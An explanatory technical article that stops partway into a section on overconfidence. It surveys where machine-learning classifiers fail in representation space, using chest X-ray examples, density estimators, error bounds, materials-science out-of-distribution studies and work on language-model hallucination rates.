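# Where learned models fail in representation space: sparse regions, class overlaps, small subgroups and combined distribution shifts

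## Representation spaces, density and distribution shift

A machine-learning classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Modern classifiers first turn the input into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and then predict the class from that vector. These vectors are also called embeddings, and the space they occupy is the model's representation space. Errors tend to cluster in this space, so a model that is 95% accurate overall may be wrong half the time on some recognisable kind of input. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that no existing method makes a model robust to everything, and that it is more practical to find out which regions of input are safe or risky for a given model.

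Learned models are thought most likely to fail in four kinds of region: those with few training examples, those where classes overlap, small subgroups within a class, and those where inputs differ from the training conditions in several ways at once. A chest X-ray classifier can encounter all four.

### The two halves of a classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a model that classifies chest X-rays as "normal" or "abnormal". Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, write such a model as $f = \varphi \circ l \circ g$. The feature extractor $g$, which is nearly the whole network, maps an image $x$ to a vector $g(x)$ with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels. The linear output layer $l$ computes a score for each class $c$, usually $w_c \cdot g(x) + b_c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned in training. Finally, $\varphi$ converts the scores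 into probabilities, and the model predicts the most probable class.

The output layer receives only the vector, so two films with the same vector get the same answer, however different they look to a radiologist. Films with nearby vectors get similar scores, because the difference between their scores for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot (g(x) - g(x'))$, which cannot exceed the length of $w_c$ times the distance between the vectors.

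That explains why neighbours get similar treatment. Training also makes films that get similar treatment end up as neighbours. A linear layer can only divide the space with flat boundaries, so training has to adjust $g$ until films with the same label lie on the same side. To measure this effect, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven standard image datasets and continued long after the networks had fitted almost every training example. The vectors of each class shrank towards the class average, the averages spread out at equal angles, and the networks came to assign each example to the class with the nearest average.

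This picture holds for training images, in the last layer, after long training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the effect is weaker in earlier layers. The picture also depends on the labels. Training on the label "abnormal" does not reward $g$ for separating a collapsed lung from an enlarged heart, so two films can be close in representation space even though a doctor would never confuse them.

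### Four difficult films

Most chest films show a patient standing upright. Suppose only a few dozen of 100,000 training images show a patient lying on one side. A new side-lying film may then get a vector with hardly any training vectors near it. The density at a point is how many training examples lie near it, which one can estimate from the distances to the nearest neighbours or with a smoothing function called a kernel. A sparse region has low density. Density describes only the training set, so side-lying films could be routine in some hospital and still fall in a sparse region of this model.

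A second film shows a faint shadow that one radiologist calls pneumonia and another dismisses. For VinDr-CXR, a public collection of adult chest X-rays, three radiologists independently labelled every training image. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained classifiers on it and counted a disease as present if at least one of the three had reported it. Under that rule, two nearly identical films can carry opposite labels because one of the three readers was more cautious. A sensible $g$ places these films close together, so the classes overlap: the neighbourhood contains both labels however many films it holds.

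Pneumothorax, air in the chest that makes a lung collapse, is one of many conditions within the "abnormal" class, and it has subtypes of its own. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set of a large public dataset already had a drain. The untreated cases are the smaller subgroup, but they are the ones in which a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

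The last film shows a six-year-old and was taken on a make of scanner that is not in the training set. Children's anatomy differs from adults', and the scanner also affects the image. A radiology resident interviewed for *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) named the scanner as the main source of variety in chest X-rays, since image texture differs between manufacturers. The model might handle either change alone. When two or more shifts in different attributes affect the same data, they are called concurrent shifts.

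### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and in use, $p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x, y)$. MIT's *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* follows the common practice of classifying shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, as when a hospital buys new scanners. In label shift, the class frequencies change, as in an epidemic. In concept shift, the same image would now get a different label, perhaps because radiologists have adopted a stricter definition of "abnormal".

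Describing the data more finely, by attributes, helps to locate failures. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) treat every input as having a list of attributes, such as scanner, age, sex and hospital, and count the label as one of them. They assume that a given combination of attributes always produces the same range of images, and that only how often each combination occurs can change. They focus on three kinds of change.

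- *Low-data drift* is a change in how often an attribute takes some value: $p_{\text{train}}(a = v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(a = v)$. Films from portable machines might make up 1% of the training set and half the work of an intensive-care ward.
- *Unseen data shift* is the extreme case, $p_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0$ with $p_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0$. The definition also requires at least two other values in training, so that the model has had some chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. A model trained on a single make of scanner has had none.
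- *Spurious correlation* is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in training and fails in use, such as the link between chest drains and pneumothorax.

With one label and one other attribute, low-data drift, unseen data shift and spurious correlation cover every possible shift in the joint distribution. That distribution is the frequency of the attribute times the frequency of the label given the attribute. Low-data drift and unseen data shift change how often each attribute value occurs, and spurious correlation changes how often each label occurs given the attribute.

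Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, reach a similar list from Bayes' theorem, with imbalance between the classes as a separate item, and their version shows how the damage arises. They split an image into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which really indicate the label, and attributes $a$, which need not:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

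Chest drains cause errors through the middle factor. If 20% of pneumothoraces in training have no drain, and 95% of all films with similar lung markings have none, the factor for a film without a drain is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The absence of a drain then cuts the estimated probability of pneumothorax to about a fifth of what the lung markings alone would give, which is wrong for an untreated patient, who would have no drain even with a pneumothorax.

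People call an input "out-of-distribution" (OOD) either because a recorded attribute is new or because its vector lies far from the training vectors, and an input can meet one criterion without the other. For example, if $g$ discards scanner texture, an X-ray from an unknown scanner may be mapped to the middle of a dense region. A shift in an attribute also doesn't always reduce performance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one of two manufacturers and tested them on the other's, after matching the test sets for age and for the frequency of pneumonia. Performance dropped in one direction and improved in the other.

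### Two sources of uncertainty

The side-lying film and the faint shadow are both hard, but more data would help only with the first. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of relevant data, and five hundred more side-lying films would probably remove most of it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the labels themselves, because of noise or class overlap. If we added five hundred more faint shadows, radiologists would disagree on a few hundred of them, and the model would at best learn how often they disagree.

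Measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, so the usual word "irreducible" is a little too strong. For example, the patient's temperature or a second view of the chest can settle some borderline films. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is chance to a spectator but close to predictable for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore only makes sense relative to a way of modelling the problem. In a representation space, if $g$ gives the same vector to two films whose pixels differ in some informative way, no output layer on top of $g$ can separate them, though a better $g$ could.

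Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call the existing discussion incoherent. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for density-based, variance-based and information-based quantities, which need not agree. A model trained on little data can also badly misestimate how much uncertainty would remain with unlimited data. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" are adequate names for causes of error but much less safe as names for numbers that a model outputs.

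### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and calibration

Average accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right, so errors on small groups barely change it. Yang and colleagues prepared a version of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset from Stanford, with groups defined by a patient attribute and the label. The smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images, or 0.3%. In a test set with the same proportions, getting every image in that group wrong would lower average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

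Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. With ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, Yang and colleagues measured 68.6% on MIMIC-CXR, 50.1% on CXRMultisite and 41.7% on CheXpert. All three tasks have two classes, so the CheXpert figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing. However, the measure requires recorded group labels, and in the same experiments models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong.

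Medical studies often report AUROC instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC also averages over subgroups. The pneumothorax classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

Calibration concerns the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, define a model as well calibrated if that probability matches the true chance of being right: of the films it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out step by step. One sorts the $n$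 predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Average calibration error depends on how the bins are drawn and is unreliable on small test sets. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, since an average can hide a large gap in one bin. The maximum can still miss a region where the model is poorly calibrated, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. For example, a model might classify 100 films with 90% confidence and get 90 right, so the bin shows no calibration error. If ten of those films show an untreated pneumothorax and the model gets only four of them right, it gets 86 of the other 90 right. Its overconfidence on the ten is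 offset by its underconfidence on the rest.

### Regions belong to a model and a dataset

A single input can fall into more than one of the four regions. An untreated pneumothorax, for example, belongs to a small subgroup that may well lie in a sparse region, and a subtle one can look enough like a healthy chest to fall where the classes overlap. If the image also comes from a new scanner, all four descriptions could fit. Formal schemes for sorting uncertain inputs allow for this. The one by Sun and colleagues lets an input count as both a boundary case and a neighbour of past mistakes.

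The regions also move when the model changes. Inácio and colleagues froze several pretrained feature extractors, trained only an output layer on adult chest X-rays, and then tested on children. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 share the same architecture and size, but RAD-DINO was pretrained on chest X-rays and DINOv2 on general images. AUROC fell from 92% to 79% with RAD-DINO and from 83% to 57% with DINOv2. A third extractor, BioViL-T, fell from 81% to 39%, worse than chance, although it was also pretrained on medical images. All three extractors were tested on the same children, so the drops differ mainly because of the extractor $g$. It is unclear how much of each drop is due to age, because the children's X-rays came from a different dataset with different equipment.

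A representation can also hide the cause of a model's errors. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training pushes networks to ignore nuisances such as image noise, so films misclassified because of them may not stand out among the embeddings. They grouped films by how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail, without using the classifier's embeddings. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions, at times nearly twice as much. Random groups are a weak baseline, and this result does not prove that the embeddings would have missed the same films. It does mean that failures that cluster in one space may be scattered or undetectable in another.

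Whether a region is sparse depends on the reference dataset as much as on the model. Adding a few thousand children's films to the reference set raises the density around the six-year-old's film without changing any parameter of $g$. The region then no longer counts as sparse, but the model's prediction for the child is unchanged.

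## Why errors rise where training data are sparse

Saying that the side-lying chest film falls in a sparse region requires a numerical measure of the density of training vectors around it. Researchers use several density estimators, which can give conflicting results for the same point.

### Measuring density

Write $z = g(x)$ for the vector of a new input and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training vectors. The simplest measure is the mean distance from $z$ to the set $N_k(z)$ of its $k$ nearest training vectors:

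$$d_k(z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(z)} \lVert z - z_j \rVert$$

Large distances to the nearest training vectors indicate a sparse region. These distances also give an estimate of density. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest training vector, a ball of that radius around the point holds $k$ of the $n$ training vectors, so the density there is roughly $k / (n V_d r_k^d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

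A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on every training vector and adds up the bumps at $z$:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n (2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_j \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The user chooses the width $h$. A very small $h$ makes almost every new point look isolated, and a very large one smooths away real gaps.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores individual neighbours. It treats each class $c$ as a single Gaussian cloud with average $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures how far $z$ lies from the average relative to the spread of the cloud in that direction:

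$$M_c(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)}$$

Suppose a class has four training vectors in two dimensions: (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2). They form two small clumps, six units apart. The class average is (3, 1), the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. With $k = 2$ and $h = 1$, the estimators give these values for three new points:

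| New point | Mean distance to 2 nearest | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), inside a clump | 1.00 | 0.048 | 1.0 |
| (3, 1), between the clumps | 3.16 | 0.0011 | 0.0 |
| (3, 4), above the gap | 3.61 | 0.00012 | 3.0 |

All four training vectors lie at a squared distance of 10 from (3, 1), so the kernel density there is $e^{-5}/2\pi$, about a forty-fifth of the density inside a clump. But the point's Mahalanobis distance is zero, the lowest of the three, because it is the class average. Real classes can have this shape too. If upright and side-lying films are both labelled "normal", their overall average may fall where there are no films.

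### Distances in many dimensions

A representation space usually has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes it much harder to fill densely with examples. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives the typical spacing between $n$ examples that evenly fill a region of volume $V_0$ in $d$ dimensions as about $(V_0/n)^{1/d}$. Halving the spacing therefore takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is 4 times in two dimensions, about a million times in twenty, and about $10^{30}$ times in a hundred.

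Distances between points also become more alike as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent, its mean grows in proportion to $d$ but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For points from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/d}$ of the mean, which is 100% in two dimensions and about 3% in 2,048. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour is therefore hardly nearer than a random training example.

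The problem is less severe for trained representations, because their coordinates are far from independent. The vectors occupy a thin part of the space, with neural collapse as the extreme case. The difficulty therefore depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* describes a method by Zeni and colleagues that uses the intrinsic dimension in the ball formula above and chooses $k$ separately for each point. The resulting density correlates with the errors of models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. Willimetz and Grajciar (2025), in *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, instead use principal component analysis to keep only the directions with the most variance, then compute a kernel density from the nearest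 neighbours.

The estimated density depends strongly on the choice of $d$. If one point's neighbours are 3.16 times as far away as another's, the ball formula gives the first point a density 10 times lower in two dimensions and $10^{10}$ times lower in twenty. For a fixed $k$, the order of the points doesn't depend on $d$, so a ranking by density is more reliable than the densities themselves.

### Why missing examples lead to errors

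Training compares the model with the truth only at the training examples. Everywhere else, the prediction depends on how the model fills in the space between them, and the error can grow with the size of the space. To see how fast, suppose that the true value $y$ changes by at most $L_y$ per unit of distance and the model's prediction $f$ by at most $L_f$. (Functions with such a limit are called Lipschitz continuous.) If the model's error at the nearest training point $z_j$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

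$$|f(z) - y(z)| \le |f(z) - f(z_j)| + |f(z_j) - y(z_j)| + |y(z_j) - y(z)| \le \varepsilon + (L_f + L_y) \lVert z - z_j \rVert.$$

Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, prove a bound on the largest expected error over a pool of points, allowing for noisy labels. The bound rises linearly with the fill distance, the greatest distance from any point in the pool to its nearest training point. To test this, they chose training sets by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. On three datasets and with two regression models, this reduced the maximum error far more than other sampling methods did, but it did not reliably reduce the average error compared with random selection. That is to be expected, because few test points lie in the emptiest parts of the space.

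The inequality is only an upper limit, so a model can still be right in an empty region if the target is flat there or continues in the way the model assumes. $L_y$ can also matter more than distance. In *Continuous and Differentiable Neural Network Representations of the Surfzone Sea-Surface* (2026), a network fitted to laser scans of waves had its largest errors where the scans were densest, probably because the surface had the most fine detail there.

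The most common kind of network is built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network fills the gaps between training points with flat pieces joined at creases, so it can only approximate a curved target. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a straight line through two points on a curve, a distance $h$ apart, misses the curve between them by up to about $h^2 \max |y''| / 8$, where $y''$ measures the curvature, so doubling the gap can quadruple the error.

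Rocha and colleagues also fitted a network with twelve hidden units to the curve $y = x^2$, using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced examples. With more examples, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of creases the network used rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra examples mostly helped training put the creases in the right places. Where there are no examples, the data don't constrain the creases, and the pieces stay large. In $d$ dimensions, a ReLU network needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ pieces to keep the error below $\varepsilon$, or $10^{10}$ pieces for an error of 0.01 in ten dimensions. Beyond the last training example, the outermost piece continues in a straight line, which is one source of overconfidence in sparse regions.

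The weights that set these pieces are shared across the whole input space, and the thousands of upright films have had nearly all the influence on them. The model's answer for the side-lying film is therefore largely a by-product of fitting the upright ones.

In simple cases, errors do rise where training data are sparse. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) uses genetic programming to evolve a formula that fits the training data, then plots the formula's errors against kernel density. The errors rise as density falls, most clearly for test points outside the range of the training data.

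### A bound that contains density

*Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* (Ramalho and Miranda, 2019) gave early evidence that image classifiers make more errors where training data are sparse. Ramalho and Miranda used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured how far each validation image lay from the training images in the network's last layer. Misclassified images were farther away on average. However, distance predicted mistakes less well than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.772 for mean distance and 0.786 for Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.844 for confidence. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that many mistakes lie close to training images, where the network can't tell the classes apart. A small second network that used both the neighbouring training images and the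 confidence did best, with an AUROC of 0.862, so the neighbours provided information that the confidence lacked.

In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) derived a formula that explicitly includes training sample density. They start from the flat pieces of a ReLU network. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and all inputs with the same on-off pattern $i$ lie on the same piece and share a linear function $h_i$.

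The obvious estimate of the error on a piece is the average error on the $N_i$ training examples that fall on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a result on averages of independent samples, the true error exceeds this observed error by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2N_i}$ with probability above $1 - \delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.14 with 100 examples and 0.68 with four. In a deep network, almost every test image has a pattern that no training image shares, so $N_i = 0$ and the margin is infinite.

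Ji and colleagues therefore let each piece borrow examples from pieces with similar patterns. The weight of a borrowed example falls with the number of units whose on-off state differs. Adding up these weights for piece $i$, and scaling so that all pieces together sum to 1, gives a density $\mathbb{P}(h_i)$. Their theorem then states that, with probability above $1 - \delta$,

$$R^*(h_i) \le \hat R^*(h_i) + \frac{1}{\mathbb{P}(h_i)} \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

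Here $\hat R^*(h_i)$ is the weighted training error around the piece, $R^*(h_i)$ is its expected value over repeated draws of the training set, and $N$ is the total number of training examples. Halving the density doubles the last term because, in the proof, one training example can change the weighted error by at most $1/(N\,\mathbb{P}(h_i))$. Where density is low, a few unrepresentative examples can therefore move the estimate a long way.

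This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. $R^*$ is a smoothed mixture of errors on many pieces and can exceed 1, so it is not the probability of an error on a particular input. With 50,000 training examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and only 1,000 equally dense pieces, the last term alone is about 6. Hoeffding's inequality also requires a model that does not depend on the sample, but the networks in the experiments were trained on the same examples used in the formula. The formula gives a reason to rank inputs by density, but experiments are needed to test whether the ranking works.

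Ji and colleagues tested the bound on two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the patterns of the last ReLU layer. On CIFAR-10, the bound predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.907 for VGG16 and 0.889 for ResNet50. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are, scored 0.914 and 0.890. The bound was better than entropy at recognising images from a different dataset of house numbers, scoring 0.886 against 0.869 for VGG16 and 0.915 against 0.858 for ResNet50.

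Rejecting the images with the highest bounds raised the CIFAR-100 models' accuracy on the rest from 70–73% to an average of 90–92% across all rejection thresholds, including very strict ones. Rejecting images by entropy raised accuracy about as much. In these experiments, density predicted error well on familiar kinds of image but added little to the information already in the output probabilities.

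### Leaving elements out of materials data

CIFAR test images resemble the training images, so few of them lie in truly empty regions. A harder test is to leave a whole kind of example out of training. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, 2025) did this for models that predict properties of crystals, and found that most of the supposedly novel test data lay in regions that the training data covered well.

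According to the study's 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues used three databases of computed materials, with 76,000, 146,000 and about a million entries, and focused on formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In each of over 700 tasks, they trained a model on everything except one group of materials and tested it on that group. A group might be all structures with a given element, with elements from one row of the periodic table, or with a given type of crystal symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 members. The models ranged from ensembles of decision trees to ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds.

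A model's $R^2$ is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average of the test values, and negative if it does worse. On the 146,000-entry database, ALIGNN had an $R^2$ above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that left out an element, and XGBoost, a simpler decision-tree method, did so in 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 in every task that left out a symmetry group. The bad results were mostly in tasks that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. A shortage of training examples does not explain them, since training set size correlated only weakly with the score.

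How novel an element is to a model depends on how the inputs represent it. A model can handle an element absent from its training data because its inputs describe atoms by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. Magnesium's attributes, for example, are similar to those of elements in the training data. A language model that took the crystal descriptions as text, with each element just a symbol, did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model in most of the element tasks.

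Li and colleagues therefore give the two senses of "out-of-distribution" separate names. All of the 700 tasks are statistically OOD, because some attribute is distributed differently from in training. A test set is representationally OOD only if its vectors lie outside the region that the training vectors occupy. To decide which vectors do, they

- projected the vectors onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together,
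- computed a Gaussian kernel density of the training points at each test point in that plane, and
- counted a test point as covered if the density was above 0.001.

By this measure, 76% of the magnesium structures were inside the covered region, and the other 24% had a much lower $R^2$. For oxygen, 87% of structures were outside, with an $R^2$ near 0, while the 13% inside had an $R^2$ above 0.9. For hydrogen, 13% were also inside, with an $R^2$ of 0.8. The measure therefore identified badly predicted materials in an easy task and well-predicted ones in hard tasks, which a label such as "contains oxygen" could not do.

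Google DeepMind researchers had earlier trained models on materials with few elements and presented their success on structures with five or more as an emergent ability of large-scale deep learning. Li and colleagues found that 92% of such structures lie inside the region covered by the training data, so the models were interpolating. Their error also fell steadily as the training set grew, with no sudden drop.

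More training data can increase errors outside the region the data cover. When Li and colleagues left hydrogen compounds out of training and increased the training set from 10,000 to a million structures, the average error on those compounds rose about fivefold, while the error on familiar materials kept falling. With the small training set, the errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero, but with the large one the model consistently overestimated their energies. When fluorine was left out, the error also grew as the training set increased from 100 to 100,000 structures.

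Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training domain but leave the exact cause open. One plausible explanation is that the added structures, none of which contained hydrogen, reinforced relations that hold elsewhere without correcting them where they fail. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it covers the regions where data are missing. In the hospital example, 100,000 more upright films might do just as little for the side-lying patient.

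Average error falls as density rises, but density does not determine the error at an individual point. Li and colleagues point out that some test points in dense areas have large errors and many in sparse areas have small ones.

UMAP also tries to preserve which points are neighbours but does not preserve distances or densities, so a gap on the plane may not be a gap in the original space. It can place unrelated materials next to each other, which makes a novel material look covered. The density threshold of 0.001 applies only to a particular plot, since doubling the scale of both axes would divide every density by four. $R^2$ depends on how much the true energies vary within a group, so differences in $R^2$ inside and outside the covered region can partly reflect differences in that variation.

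Two other studies measure density without projecting the data onto a plane and still find a relation between density and error. Willimetz and Grajciar used kernel density in a space with more than two dimensions to flag unfamiliar atomic structures across several chemical systems and prediction models. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) used kernel density in the models' feature space to separate materials for which a model is reliable from those for which it isn't, and the results agreed well with the size of the actual errors.

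Distance from the training data can be a fairly poor way to identify high-error samples, even when those samples are clearly farther away on average. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the worst tenth of predictions of fungal richness in soil accounted for 39.7% of the total error. Those samples lay farther from the training data in embedding space, by 0.83 standard deviations. But flagging the farthest tenth of samples caught only 16.5% of the total error, where a random tenth would catch 10%.

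### Facts that occur once in the training text

Nearby examples help only if the answer changes gradually from one to the next. Birthdays are an extreme case where it does not, since knowing the birthdays of a thousand Hungarian chemists does not help predict another chemist's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses such arbitrary facts to derive a minimum error rate for language models, whose plausible but false statements are called hallucinations.

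The argument relies on an estimator that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two obscure people once each. The singleton rate is the share of mentions whose fact occurs only once, here 2 in 10. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the remaining nine don't include that person's birthday. The singleton rate therefore estimates the chance that the next mention will be of someone missing from the text, here 20%.

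For such a person, the model has 365 dates to choose from and no basis for choosing. It could avoid errors by answering "I don't know", but a base model, which has only learned to imitate its training text, will state dates about as often as the text does. So it guesses, and is almost always wrong. The model may well have memorised the facts that occur once, so it need not get those wrong, but their number indicates how many other facts it has never seen.

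Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With a training set of $N$ examples, a singleton rate $\text{sr}$ and at least $E$ possible wrong answers per question, the error rate satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own outputs and the training examples fall among the answers the model gives a high probability. Ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss.

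With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 percentage points and the theorem gives no useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, since for the larger training set some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

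The floor applies only to calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large. Developers can also train a model after pretraining to say "I don't know", though Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for it. The theorem also assumes that the facts have no pattern, which is true of birthdays but not of most things people ask about.

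This argument about sparse data does not depend on a representation space. An obscure chemist's name might have a vector in the middle of a crowded region of chemists, and the model would still have no basis for predicting the date. A density estimate based on those neighbours would not show that the model's answer was unreliable.

### Gaps between embedding clusters

Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes that some hallucinations arise in identifiable regions of embedding space. In this account, the vectors for words form clusters of related meanings, and a request for a combination of ideas absent from the training text leads the model into a "coverage gap", where no cluster supports an answer. Similarity to every cluster centre should be low there. Korun distinguishes a coverage gap from drifting towards generic words when the context is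 weak, and from settling in the wrong cluster when the context is ambiguous.

The initial evidence concerns only the clusters. Korun grouped the vocabularies of 11 language models into 40 clusters each and found that words were reliably more similar to their own cluster centre than to the others. But the analysis used static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. A new combination of familiar words has no position of its own in such a space, so the analysis could not have found the proposed kind of gap. Korun also proposed a detector but did not benchmark it.

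*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) later tested this directly. Korun gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 15 prompts for each of the three failure types. The prompts for coverage gaps combined specialist terms, as in "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups". The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens (words or parts of words), and Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

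The predicted signature did not appear. In the model's last layer, average similarity to the nearest cluster centre was 0.9930 for coverage-gap prompts and 0.9933 and 0.9936 for the other two groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in any of the 20 runs. A classifier that applied Korun's cluster thresholds to the static embeddings was nearly useless, assigning 29.5% of tokens to the right type. Korun compares this with 33% for guessing, but 16% of the tokens fell into none of the three types, so the fair comparison is about 28%.

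Vector length, however, did distinguish the coverage-gap prompts. Static vectors of the generated words were longer, which Korun attributes to the words being rarer. Last-layer vectors were about 3% shorter in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference from either of the other two groups was significant in at most 4 runs. Korun acknowledges that vector length may simply reflect unusual vocabulary, since the prompts themselves contained rare or invented terms.

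*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) rescaled the last-layer vectors to give every direction equal variance, and doubled the number of prompts to 30 per type. Similarity to the nearest cluster centre now followed the predicted order: 0.180 for ambiguous prompts, 0.172 for weak context and 0.168 for coverage gaps. After correction for multiple tests, coverage gaps differed significantly from ambiguous prompts in 8 of 20 runs, and from weak context in only one.

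The larger set of prompts also showed that an earlier result was misleading. A measure of how evenly a vector's similarity was spread over the clusters had separated the groups in 18 of 20 runs with the original 15 prompts, but did so in only one run with 30. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds had not revealed the problem, because every repetition used the same prompts.

Korun compared kinds of prompt but never checked whether the generated text was false. The model might continue a prompt about invented science with vague but harmless text. For now, the idea that hallucinations occur in gaps between clusters has only weak support from one small model and has not been tested against actual errors.

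## Overconfidence in sparse regions

A wrong prediction does less harm if the model's confidence is low, because people can then check it. For example, a hospital can send the X-ray to a radiologist. This safeguard is weakest in sparse regions, where confidence tends to fall but accuracy usually falls further.

### How a linear output layer becomes certain

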